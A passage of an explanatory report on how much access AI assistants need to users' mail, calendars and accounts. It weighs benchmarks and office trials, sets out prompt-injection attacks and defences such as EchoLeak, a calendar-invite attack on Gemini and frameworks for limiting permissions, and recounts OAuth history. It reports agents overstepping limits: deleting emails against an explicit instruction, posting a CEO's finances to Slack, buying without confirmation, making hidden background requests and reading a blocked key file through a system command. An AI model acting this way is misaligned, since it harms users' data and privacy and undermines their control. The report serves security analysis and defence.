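*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also compared full logs with retrieved snippets, using three small models on a simulated Android phone. With irrelevant entries removed from the logs, one model completed more tasks with snippets (20.4% against 13.6%) and another completed more with the full log (15.6% against 13.7%). These scores are too low to settle much, but they don't support a general rule that an assistant should hold everything.

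Access to a person's information also does not ensure that an assistant will use it well. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on messages and calendar entries written for 100 invented people. The entries imply facts without stating them. For example, pharmacy pickups and insurance copayments point to an illness nobody names. The models had a person's complete logs and answered questions of increasing difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study, scored 94.8% on single facts, 72.9% on questions about what had changed over time, and 64.2% on requests that conflict with the person's circumstances, such as whether to skip a pill for a few days because they feel fine. The researchers asked every question three times, and the model earned full credit all three times on under 5% of these conflicting requests.

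Full credit was hard to get because it also required citing the right evidence, and many of the failures were omissions rather than falsehoods. Irrelevant text did not seem to be the cause, since accuracy on the harder questions barely changed when the researchers raised the amount of it from one to two and a half times the amount of relevant text. Newer models may well do better, but Ning and colleagues reported a similar gap in October 2026, with Claude Opus 5 carrying out 91.6% of the required actions but getting only 47.7% of tasks entirely right for the particular user.

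The best evidence for the value of accumulated data comes from real use. *VisionClaw* (2026) describes a trial in which participants wore smart glasses connected to an always-on assistant. At first they mostly asked about the weather, the news and products. In later weeks they asked for briefings before meetings, which the assistant compiled from their calendar, email and lab notes. The researchers see "a form of data network effect", in which use adds context and context encourages more use. But the participants were also learning what the device could do and setting up new functions in those weeks, so the change cannot be attributed to accumulated data alone.

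One participant imported years of Google, Facebook, ChatGPT and Evernote records and could then ask what had happened on the same day five years earlier. Even this ambitious use of memory did not need a live connection to the old accounts, because an import is a copy made once. It did require keeping an enormous amount of data, which is a separate concern.

### Acting while the user is away

An assistant can work while the user is away only if the user has given it permission in advance. How broad that permission must be, and how long it must last, depends on the job.

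*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tests agents on errands that a user delegates and then stops watching. The agent can still send the user questions, and messages from other people keep arriving while it works. The agent needs access after the user stops watching, but that access can end when the errand does. This makes errands an easier case than jobs with no natural end.

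| Job | What must stay open in the user's absence | A narrower alternative to the whole mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a refund | The accounts involved, until the matter is closed | A task grant with a deadline |
| Summarize the week's invoices every Friday | Reading access at set times | Read-only access to one folder, where the service offers it |
| React if an airline cancels a flight | A watch for one kind of message | A mail rule that forwards airline messages to the assistant |
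| Notice anything important, whatever it is | Every source, all the time | None |

TripIt, a travel organizer, has long built itineraries from confirmation emails that its users forward, so they don't have to give it access to their inboxes. Forwarding alone would not be enough to rebook the passenger's flight, which also requires access to the calendar and the airline account. But the user could agree in advance that a cancellation notice gives the assistant access to both for an hour, with a limit on the fare. This is still standing access, since the permission waits for an event that may never happen, but it is much narrower than permanent access to everything.

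Only the last row of the table needs access that is both broad and lasting. It is valuable because the assistant may catch something the user never thought to worry about, such as a passport that expires before a trip. It also requires the most judgment, because the assistant has no instructions about what matters.

Chen and colleagues tested that judgment with 64 tasks in which the agent receives no request. It is given the time, the place, what is on the phone's screen and what the user has done before, and must act, ask first or do nothing. For example, ordering coffee when the user arrives at the office in the morning may suit one person and annoy another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, handled 84.4% of the easier cases and 53.1% of the harder ones. In 60% of its failures, it intervened when the situation did not warrant it; in 20%, it did not act when it should have; and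 in 5%, it continued after the user had said no. These shares are based on only about 20 failures, so they indicate only a tendency.

More cautious models often failed to act when they should have. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B correctly stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases that called for silence, but it acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action, compared with 70.8% for Sonnet. A maker can therefore reduce unwanted interventions by choosing a more cautious model, but doing so removes much of the reason for granting the access.

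This problem is smaller if the assistant may read widely but only alert the user. It can still spot the expiring passport, and when it misjudges, the user gets a needless notification instead of a needless purchase. The passenger would lose a little time, because the phone would have to wake them before the assistant could book, but for most discoveries such a delay hardly matters.

### Time savings in real offices

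All but one of the studies so far use simulated users or invented data. Field evidence on a much larger scale comes from offices, where many employers have given staff Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can use the mail, files and calendar that an employee already has permission to open, for as long as the employer keeps the license.

The UK's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in a trial from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The figure usually quoted from the trial, an average saving of 26 minutes a day, is based entirely on participants' own estimates. People are poor at estimating how much time they have saved, and those who enjoy a new tool may overstate it.

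The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of Copilot more closely. The trial ran with 1,000 licenses in the last three months of 2024. Evaluators surveyed and interviewed staff, and observed people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. Most users were satisfied. In the observed tasks, Copilot users summarized reports and wrote emails faster and better, though the time saved on emails was tiny. They analyzed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive.

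*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a randomized experiment by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, gives a firmer measurement. It followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms, some of whom received Copilot by lottery, and used activity records from the software instead of asking people how much time they had saved. In the second half of the six-month study, workers who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of their work. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, but the lottery and the activity records leave less room for wishful thinking than a survey does.

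The civil servants' estimate of 26 minutes a day comes to a little over two hours in a working week, which is close to the experiment's figure of two hours. But the civil servants were estimating savings across all their work, while the experiment recorded time spent in one kind of program.

None of these studies isolates the value of access, because a Copilot license supplies the model and the access together. Each compares people who had Copilot with people who did not, or with their own memory of working without it. Much of what employees used it for, such as drafting a reply, condensing a report or summarizing a meeting, needs only the item being worked on. A copy of the same model that could read only one open document at a time might have produced a large part of the savings. The trials also ran in 2023 and 2024, when office assistants mostly waited for a request, so they provide little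 evidence about what an assistant can achieve by acting while its user is away.

### Experiments that vary the access itself

A few researchers have varied an assistant's access while holding other things constant. *Claw-Anything* (2026) changes how much of the user's recorded activity an agent can see, how many services it can use, and whether it can operate graphical apps or only type commands. Wider access made more tasks possible, although agents struggled to coordinate the different kinds of interface. Part of that result is almost self-evident, since no agent can report an appointment from a calendar it cannot open. It is harder to establish how often people's requests depend on a source they would not have thought to share.

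*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) compares 14 arrangements, ranging from an agent that knows nothing about the user to one with a full profile in its instructions. In between, the agent can look up emails or parts of the profile, sometimes with certain parts blocked, as a privacy setting might do. This is the right sort of design for the question, but the paper uses it to study an agent's economic recommendations, not how much work the agent gets done.

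These experiments vary how much the assistant can access, and those with earlier sessions or activity logs also vary what it remembers. No published experiment appears to vary how long access lasts by giving the same assistant the same work, once with standing access and once with access to the same sources granted task by task. Such a trial would need to count each version's missed opportunities to help, interruptions and unwanted actions. It would also have to run for weeks or months, because events such as flight cancellations are rare, and a test made up of separate requests can't include one that happens while the user is asleep.

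## How does each added permission increase what can go wrong?

The risk of a new permission depends on what the assistant can already do, because permissions that are fairly harmless separately can do damage together. An assistant that can read a bank balance but can't send anything can't reveal the balance, and neither can one that can post to a work chat but can't read anything private. An assistant with both permissions can post the balance to the chat, as happened to a chief executive in 2026.

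In January 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to compile a news digest and email it to him at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the assistant sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts. Whatever went wrong, the assistant could text these people only because Boyd had added that permission.

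### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known account of which permissions are dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model;
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data away.

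An attacker can steal data through an AI assistant only if malicious instructions reach the model, the model can open something worth stealing, and the data can get to the attacker. If any of these conditions is missing, the theft fails even when the model follows the malicious instructions completely.

Access to a mailbox can give an assistant three capabilities at once, since it can read messages from strangers, read private letters, and send data out. The ability to send data is easy to overlook in other tools. A tool that opens web pages can also send data, because the request for a page can carry it inside the web address. A picture that an app loads automatically, or a link that the user clicks, can send data the same way.

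Companies sell filters that try to recognize hostile text. Willison distrusts them because the sellers typically claim to catch about 95% of attacks, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through. He advises removing one of the three capabilities, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing network requests and which it began offering to ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026. Hostile text can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers, but it has fewer ways to send anything to an attacker. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, praised the design because the restrictions don't depend on a model's judgment. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. OpenAI's security chief,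 Dane Stuckey, recommended the mode only for people at elevated risk, since it makes the product less useful.

That loss of usefulness is the main practical objection to the trifecta. Reading mail from strangers, looking things up in private records and replying is much of what people want an assistant to do. Joe Sullivan, a former security chief at Facebook, says in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes these assistants productive can also endanger their users. He advises starting with narrow access and expanding it as the assistant earns trust.

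The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges, so it leaves out an assistant that deletes files or spends money on a stranger's instructions. It also includes only whether an assistant has each capability, not how much access it has, so an assistant that can open one calendar counts the same as one that can open ten years of mail.

### Counting the routes

A rough count shows how the combinations multiply. Suppose a broadly connected assistant has the following permissions:

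- It reads four kinds of material in which strangers can put text: emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages.
- It can open five private stores: the mailbox, the calendar, the file store, the address book and the bank records.
- It has four ways to send data out: email, a work chat, file-sharing links and web requests.

Each route for theft combines one item from each list. For example, a hostile invitation could lead the assistant to look up the bank records and post them in the work chat. There are 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 such routes. The table compares this assistant with narrower ones.

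| Assistant | Places for strangers' text | Private stores | Ways out | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except mail | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| Everything, including mail | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| Everything, but mail is read-only | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Calendar only, read-only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Connecting mail adds 44 routes, more than doubling the count, because mail belongs on all three lists. If the assistant held no other permissions, connecting mail would create only one route. The user sees a consent screen about mail, but the 44 new routes depend mostly on choices the user made on other screens.

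A task that is only allowed to read the calendar can't send data out, even if a stranger sends an invitation containing malicious instructions. This assumes that the app showing the answer doesn't load images or other web addresses that the model puts in it. If it does, loading them can send data out, even though the task's listed permissions don't include a way to do so.

Some routes for leaking data are more likely than others. Anyone can send an email, but few strangers can edit a shared document. A sent email may leave a copy that the user notices later, while a web request may leave no trace the user ever sees. All the routes share the same weak point, the model that handles them, so an assistant with 80 routes is not 80 times as likely to leak as an assistant with one. The number of routes measures how many options an attacker has once hostile text has fooled the model.

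A simple product separates the things that permissions change from the things they don't:

expected loss = hostile texts read × chance that each one fools the model × average loss when one does

Each permission that lets the assistant read text from strangers raises the chance that it will encounter a malicious instruction. Whether it follows that instruction depends mainly on the model and the defenses around it. If it does, the potential damage grows with the number of private data stores it can read and the power of the actions it can take. Removing every way for the assistant to send data out eliminates the part of that damage that comes from theft.

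Duration also affects the first term. An assistant that opens a mailbox for ten minutes to find a hotel confirmation will probably read no hostile messages, while one that reads all incoming mail for a year will read every one that arrives. Some assistants also use standing access more often than their owners realize. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, describes how NewCore, a company that sells controls for AI agents, tested xAI's Grok Bot. Over five days, two bots on employees' accounts made 31 requests to calendar, email, Slack and other services while nobody was talking to them, sometimes with the laptop shut. One employee had turned down the bot's offer of a morning check-in four times. The requests did not appear in the bot's chat history. They reached no data because NewCore's system held each one for approval, and none was approved. xAI said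 the background check-ins were intended, and it has since given administrators a setting to turn them off.

### Attacks on working assistants

The most widely reported attack on a mail assistant is EchoLeak, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. In the demonstration, an outsider sends an employee an email containing text meant for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot searches for relevant material and takes in the hostile email along with internal documents. Its answer includes a web address with confidential information in it, and the employee's software loads that address automatically, as it would load a picture. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim published it and said that no customers were affected.

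In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated an attack that hid instructions in a calendar invitation. Google's Gemini read the instructions when the user asked about upcoming appointments. In one version, Gemini then turned off the lights and opened the shutters in an apartment. The attack needed no private data and no way to send anything out. It worked because the user had connected smart-home devices to the same assistant that read invitations from strangers.

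A 2026 case shows how hard it is to list every way an assistant could leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could email its own user without approval, and those emails could contain pictures stored on outside servers. When the user opened one, the mail program fetched the pictures, and the request could pass data to whoever ran the server. Willison notes that the data could include download links that opened the user's stored files without a login.

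In the other case, the data came from Claude's memories of past conversations, with no mailbox or file store connected. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web-browsing tool to prevent hostile pages from extracting these memories, but in July 2026 Ayush Paul found that the tool could still follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a website on which Claude's choice of links revealed, piece by piece, the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap. An assistant's memories are therefore also a store of private data, and they may remain after the user has disconnected every account.

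Willison's 2025 article lists 17 attacks of this general kind on commercial products, going back to April 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. He adds that no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from several companies, because the dangerous combination exists only in the user's own setup.

Researchers found most of these flaws, but criminals are also writing text aimed at assistants. Heaton cites work by the security firm Barracuda on phishing emails containing text that software can read but people can't see. One contained instructions for a summarizing assistant to add a false high-priority task of changing a supplier's bank details. An assistant that can only summarize cannot send data out, so it has no routes in the count above, but it can still put the false task in front of an employee who can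 make payments. This was a reported attempt, and Heaton gives no figure for how often such emails work.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's security researchers extended Willison's idea to cover harmful actions as well as theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

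- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

A person or some other reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three properties in one session. A session ends when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in the model's context.

Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant that receives a spam message asking it to forward the contents of the inbox. The designer can have the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. The designer can also keep all sensitive data away from the assistant, which makes sense for a test system but not for someone's real mailbox. A third option is to let the assistant read everything but send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent's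 properties may also change partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private records.

The first option is weaker than it looks, because a trusted sender can forward a hostile message or lose control of their account. The third is more robust because it still works after hostile text has reached the model.

Meta's original diagram labeled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs combined with the power to change things. Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected, in *Prompt injection*, that this pair can do harm without any access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, private or not, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, for example inside a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the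 label from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but someone now has to decide which systems are sensitive. A designer who had not counted lights and shutters as sensitive would have considered the Gemini assistant safer than it was.

Long-term memory causes another difficulty because the rule applies to one session at a time. An assistant could read a hostile web page in a session without private data, save part of it as a note, and load the note in a later session with access to the mailbox. Both sessions would satisfy the rule if the designer treated the assistant's notes as trustworthy.

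Meta names further limits. A user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also fits poorly with background work, the main reason for granting standing access, because asking a person is disruptive or ineffective there. And the rule addresses only prompt injection, so Meta says that satisfying it does not protect against the agent's own mistakes.

### Failures without an attacker

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a personal "CFO" agent to write a report on his personal finances each month. Its access to his bank was read-only, so it could look at the accounts but not move money. Mac wanted the reports to go to nobody but himself, in a group chat with his agents called "My Personal Exec Team". According to Heaton, the agent instead posted its first report in the "Exec-team" channel of his company's Slack, where the head of product saw it. The report contained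 Mac's personal balance, his savings and his largest expenses of the month.

The agent could reach Slack because Mac had connected his work account to another of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the agents sharing a single cloud computer. Mac had in effect given one agent narrow access and another agent separate access, and the system combined the two. Read-only access protected his money but not his privacy, because the dangerous permission was the one to post in Slack. He later disconnected everything, including his calendars and payment services.

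Neither of the tests above would have prevented this failure. It involved no hostile text, so an agent connected only to the bank and Slack would have had two of the three properties, which Meta's rule allows. An agent can expose private data by accident whenever it has access to the data and a way to send it out.

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

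Yue had first tested the assistant on a small, unimportant inbox, where it behaved well for weeks. She believes the size of her real inbox caused the failure. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw summarizes the earlier part to make room. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) reports her explanation that this summary may have dropped the instruction to wait. If she is right, the trial could not have revealed the problem, because the small inbox never filled the available space.

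Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. With read-only permission for mail, the assistant could not have deleted anything even if it had forgotten every instruction, and it could still have listed the suggestions the user had asked for.

An assistant with permission to spend money can also turn a request for suggestions into a purchase. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian report on agents that leak data and buy without permission, describes a shopper who had returned a swimsuit and wanted suggestions for a replacement. The agent ordered one with the refund and skipped the usual confirmation step.

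Other failures begin when an assistant reads more than it needs. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine code review, so it collected all the settings stored on the computer, including working passwords, and leaked them. A researcher also found that Grok Build, another coding assistant, was sending customers' entire code repositories to storage controlled by its maker. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), this appeared to be far more than the tool needed to answer requests, and some of the repositories may have contained passwords and access keys. The company promised to delete the data, but customers whose keys had been uploaded might still have to replace them.

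None of these reports gives a failure rate. The cases of Mac, Yue and Boyd made the news because they were striking, and nobody has counted the similar assistants that worked without incident. Banks can observe more cases, but they haven't published a rate either. Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026), quoting Axios, reports that major American banks have detected outside agents in customers' accounts, some of which attempted actions that seemed independent of the customer's request.

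### Will better models make broad access safe enough?

Defenders of broad access can reply that these problems come from immature models. If a model almost never follows a stranger's instructions, and a second model checks its actions, the number of routes may hardly matter. In the product above, a small enough chance of being fooled can offset many hostile texts and a large possible loss.

The newest published injection rates support this reply more strongly than any earlier ones. In July 2026 a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, tested current coding agents against 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in "auto mode", a setting of Anthropic's coding agent in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. A separate study measured how well the reviewing model catches dangerous commands,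 whatever their source. The model would have blocked 89% of those that Anthropic slipped into people's sessions, far more than the people themselves blocked.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is still consistent with a small risk. If the true success rate were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would all fail about one time in 18. At that rate, a criminal who sent one message to each of 100,000 assistants would fool about 400 of them. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since the attempts came from only 72 scenarios and were not fully independent. The test used coding agents, which work with different material and tools from an assistant that reads personal mail.

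Attackers can also adapt, which a fixed set of scenarios can't capture. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related tricks, repeatedly revising their attacks based on what each defense let through. Willison reports that they got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the success rate originally claimed for attacks on most of them was close to zero. Google's Model Armor, for example, stopped all the fixed attacks but only 10% of the adaptive ones. A score of zero against fixed attacks can therefore be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker will achieve, though these results predate the 2026 models, which might not do as badly.

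Willison wants to believe Anthropic's result but asks for more independent confirmation. He describes an attack whose hostile step looks like a normal part of the job, such as installing software that a project's instructions call for. He can't see how any reviewing model would catch it. A mail assistant has similar trouble with a false invoice that resembles the genuine ones.

Greater ability can also make a model better at getting around restrictions. In a 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool, hostile text on a web page led Gemini to look for a file of access keys. The tool's file reader was blocked from opening it, but Gemini found a way to read it with a system command, which the restriction did not cover. A weaker model might not have found this workaround. Narrowing one permission therefore does little to protect data that another permission can reach.

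Part of the risk comes from the software around the model, and a better model wouldn't remove it. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 publicly cataloged security flaws in OpenClaw between its release in November 2025 and their 2026 study, five of them critical. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious "skills", add-ons that extend what such an assistant can do. An outsider who finds a badly configured OpenClaw control page can read every key it stores, without having to fool the model (Krebs on Security, 2026). Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system security methods could fix many of these problems, but they consider some of the agents' capabilities insecure by design.

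OpenAI can monitor all its users for new attack patterns and block them quickly, which is an advantage over a program that each person runs alone. But by the time a pattern becomes visible, the first victims have already lost their data. Detecting accidents also requires information about what the user intended. Executives' assistants normally post financial reports in channels called "Exec-team", so a monitor would have needed information that this report was personal.

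OpenAI's advice has reflected these limits. When the company launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Stuckey called prompt injection an unsolved problem. He recommended letting the agent use logged-in accounts mainly for well-defined actions on very trusted sites, and said that asking it to fill a shopping cart was generally safer than asking it to review the user's email and do whatever seems necessary. Models have improved a good deal since then, which is now a persuasive argument for granting many everyday permissions. A user can move back the one newsletter in a thousand that an assistant wrongly archives, but if an assistant that can transfer savings makes a serious mistake for one user in a thousand, that user may never recover the money.

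## What happened when websites let apps into people's accounts?

People were letting quiz games, PDF converters and travel planners into their online accounts long before anyone connected an AI assistant to a mailbox. OAuth made lasting access easy to grant, because the user agrees once and the app can keep renewing its access token. These apps ran ordinary code that a stranger could not redirect by emailing the user, so their history shows the harm standing access can cause even without prompt injection.

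### Facebook's quiz and Gmail's outside readers

Until 2014, a new app on Facebook could ask users for information about their friends. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, built a personality quiz that did so. Around 300,000 people installed it. Facebook later estimated that the quiz had collected data on up to 87 million people, or nearly 300 for every person who had agreed. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

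Facebook stopped offering friends' data to new apps in 2014 and to existing ones a year later, but it could not recall the copies that apps had already made. When it learned in 2015 what Kogan had done, it demanded that the data be deleted and accepted written assurances. In March 2018 newspapers reported that copies had survived. Facebook then promised to cut off any app that a user had not opened for three months. That would have ended access for many unused apps, but it would hardly have hindered Kogan, who could copy everything soon after each person took the quiz. The damage came from how much data the app could reach, and access granted for a single task would have allowed it too if it had covered the same data.

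In July 2018, The Wall Street Journal reported that employees of outside companies had read Gmail users' messages. Staff at Return Path, which analyzed email for marketers, had read about 8,000 unredacted emails to help train its software. Employees at Edison Software, which made a mail app, had gone through the messages of hundreds of users while building a feature that suggests replies. Both companies said their user agreements covered the practice. A year earlier, users of Unroll.me, a free service for unsubscribing from mailing lists, had learned that its parent company sold anonymized data from their Lyft receipts to Uber.

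All these apps used permissions that someone had granted. The service that holds the data can check whether a token covers a request, but not what the developer does with the data afterward.

### Google restricts the mailbox

Google announced its response in October 2018 and began applying it in 2019. It put the permissions that let an app read mail in a new "restricted" class. Only apps that directly serve a user's email, such as mail programs and backup services, could request them. Google barred developers from selling the data or using it for advertising, and let developers' employees read messages only in narrow cases, such as when a user agreed to share specific ones. Companies that kept the data on their own servers also had to pay for an outside security assessment, which Google estimated would cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more.

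Google also split up its consent screen so that a user could allow one permission and refuse another. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (Harkous, Rahman and colleagues, 2016) describes the earlier Google Drive screen, where a user had to accept every permission an app requested or not connect it.

The rules did remove some access. In March 2019, IFTTT, a service that lets people set up automations between apps, dropped most of its Gmail functions, including all automations triggered by incoming messages. It could still send mail, but users lost functions they had chosen and found useful. The assessment fee is also much harder for a small developer to afford than for a large one.

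Google's changes mostly concerned who may ask for mail and what they may do with it afterwards, and did little to limit how long access lasts. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) report in *OAuthHub* that most services still end an app's access only after six months without touching the user's data, and that a few never end it. An app that checks for mail every morning will never reach that limit, even if its user has forgotten it.

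### Why permissions grow

Scope creep, the gradual growth of an app's permissions beyond what it needs, can happen without bad intentions. Suppose a small company makes an app that shows a user's next meeting. The app only needs to read the calendar, but the company hopes to add booking later. If it waits until then to ask for write access, every existing user will face a second consent screen, and some will hesitate or leave. So it asks for write access on the first day.

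A year later the company adds a feature that finds meeting agendas in the user's email, so the app now asks for permission to read that email. Few people use the feature, and the company drops it. The app keeps the permission because removing it takes work and no customer will notice the difference. An unneeded permission also doesn't cause an error that would alert the developers, as a missing one immediately would.

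Netskope's *AI Agents and the OAuth Trust Problem at Scale* (2026) describes the same habit among businesses that deploy AI agents, which request broad scopes "just in case" and never review them. Netskope sells tools for controlling such agents and doesn't report how often this happens, but its description is plausible given the incentives.

Broad permissions are also easier for developers to work with. Google Drive has long offered a narrow permission that covers only files the user opens with the app or picks in a window supplied by Google. Full access lets a developer design a file browser and fetch documents in the background without involving the user. Harkous and colleagues found 41 apps that requested the narrow permission, but 16 of them also requested full access, which made the narrow one pointless. The researchers could not tell whether the developers were confused or hoped to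 mislead users.

Sometimes a developer has to request more access than an app needs because no narrower permission exists. An app that builds itineraries from flight confirmations needs only those emails, but according to Li and colleagues, the Gmail permission it must use covers all of the user's messages. Google has added some narrower permissions, such as one for its calendar that reveals only when a person is free or busy. But a service would need a great many of these to match every app, and each one would give developers more to learn.

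### How much of their access do apps need?

Researchers usually measure excess access by comparing the permissions an app requests with those it seems to need. In May 2015 Harkous and colleagues picked 100 featured Google Drive apps at random, connected each to a test account and tried it out. They judged that 64 of the apps requested more access than they needed. All 64 requested access to every file in the user's drive, although Google already offered a file-by-file permission that would have been enough for 48 of them.

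Li and colleagues examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and judged that 50 of them, or 81%, requested more access than they needed. Harkous and colleagues had found 64%, but they counted an app only if an existing, narrower permission could have replaced the one it requested. Li and colleagues also counted apps whose developers had nothing narrower to request, so the higher figure doesn't show that excessive requests became more common or that Google's reforms failed. They also inferred each app's needs from its description, so they may have missed functions that the description left out.

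Li and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the 62 apps had no evident need to reach the account while the user was away, although OAuth let them do so at any time. Seven apps needed data only once, during setup, and 36 needed it only when the user did something, such as saving a diagram. The other 19 needed it on a schedule, like a digital picture frame that collects new photos every day. Li and colleagues have an interest in this result, since they propose a system that depends on it. When they searched other marketplaces for exceptions, they found that fewer than 3% of the apps they investigated needed access at unpredictable moments. One was a tool that must start work whenever a colleague submits new code.

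In Microsoft's workplace software, outsiders often cannot see what permissions an app requests. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, collected more than 8,000 apps but could match a description with a list of permissions for only 1,069. When they tried installing the same Wikipedia app through three of Microsoft's channels, only one showed any information about its permissions. Some Microsoft permissions also give much more access than a consumer might expect. One lets an app read the signed-in user's profile, and a similar one, with "All" added to its name, lets it read the profiles of everyone in the organization.

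Longo and colleagues sorted the 1,069 apps into 24 groups by what they claimed to do, then used three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions differed from those of their group. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. Some of these apps requested unusually few permissions, and the methods would miss excessive requests shared by a whole group. Requests also varied widely within groups. Among AI translation apps, almost 40% requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested between 10 and 20.

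Two more dramatic figures often appear in arguments about AI agents, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites both. The first is that accounts in company cloud systems use only 1% of their permissions. It comes from a 2023 report by Microsoft, which then sold a product for trimming unused permissions. The figure covers employees and business software, so it is poor evidence about apps connected to a personal mailbox.

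A 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permission than they needed. GitHub is a service where programmers store and share code, and a workflow is a script that runs there automatically, for instance to test a change. At the time, GitHub gave workflows a token that could both read and change the code unless the owner chose otherwise, and hardly any owner did. In 2023 GitHub made read-only access the default for new projects. The 99.8% therefore mostly reflects one default setting, which GitHub could change far more easily than the habits of thousands of developers.

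Each of these studies looked at apps at a single point in time. They show that excess permissions are common, but not whether apps asked for too much on the first day or gradually added more.

### The Drift theft

An app may go years without using a permission it doesn't need, but someone still has to store the token that grants it. An attacker who breaks into a company whose app connects to many accounts can find the tokens for all of them in one place.

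Drift is an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, the American sales software company Salesloft, connected it to 58 other tools, according to *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*, a 2025 CyberScoop article. The most important was Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

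According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, investigators hired by the company found that an intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account to download company code between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. The first known use of a token came more than four months after the first break-in.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the theft. From August 8 to at least August 18, the thief exported large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On August 9, the thief also used tokens from Drift's email connection to open a very small number of mailboxes hosted by Google. The chatbot had not malfunctioned, and the thief had not needed to deceive it. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the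 Salesforce tokens on August 20.

In an interview for The Record's *Salesloft* (2025), Larsen said there were at least 700 victims. CyberScoop gives Google's estimate as more than 700 organizations "potentially" affected. "Potentially" is the safer wording, because a thief may hold a token and never use it. CyberScoop also mentions a victim that may have been a former Drift customer, though investigators had not confirmed this. If it was, the chatbot's permission remained active after the company stopped using it.

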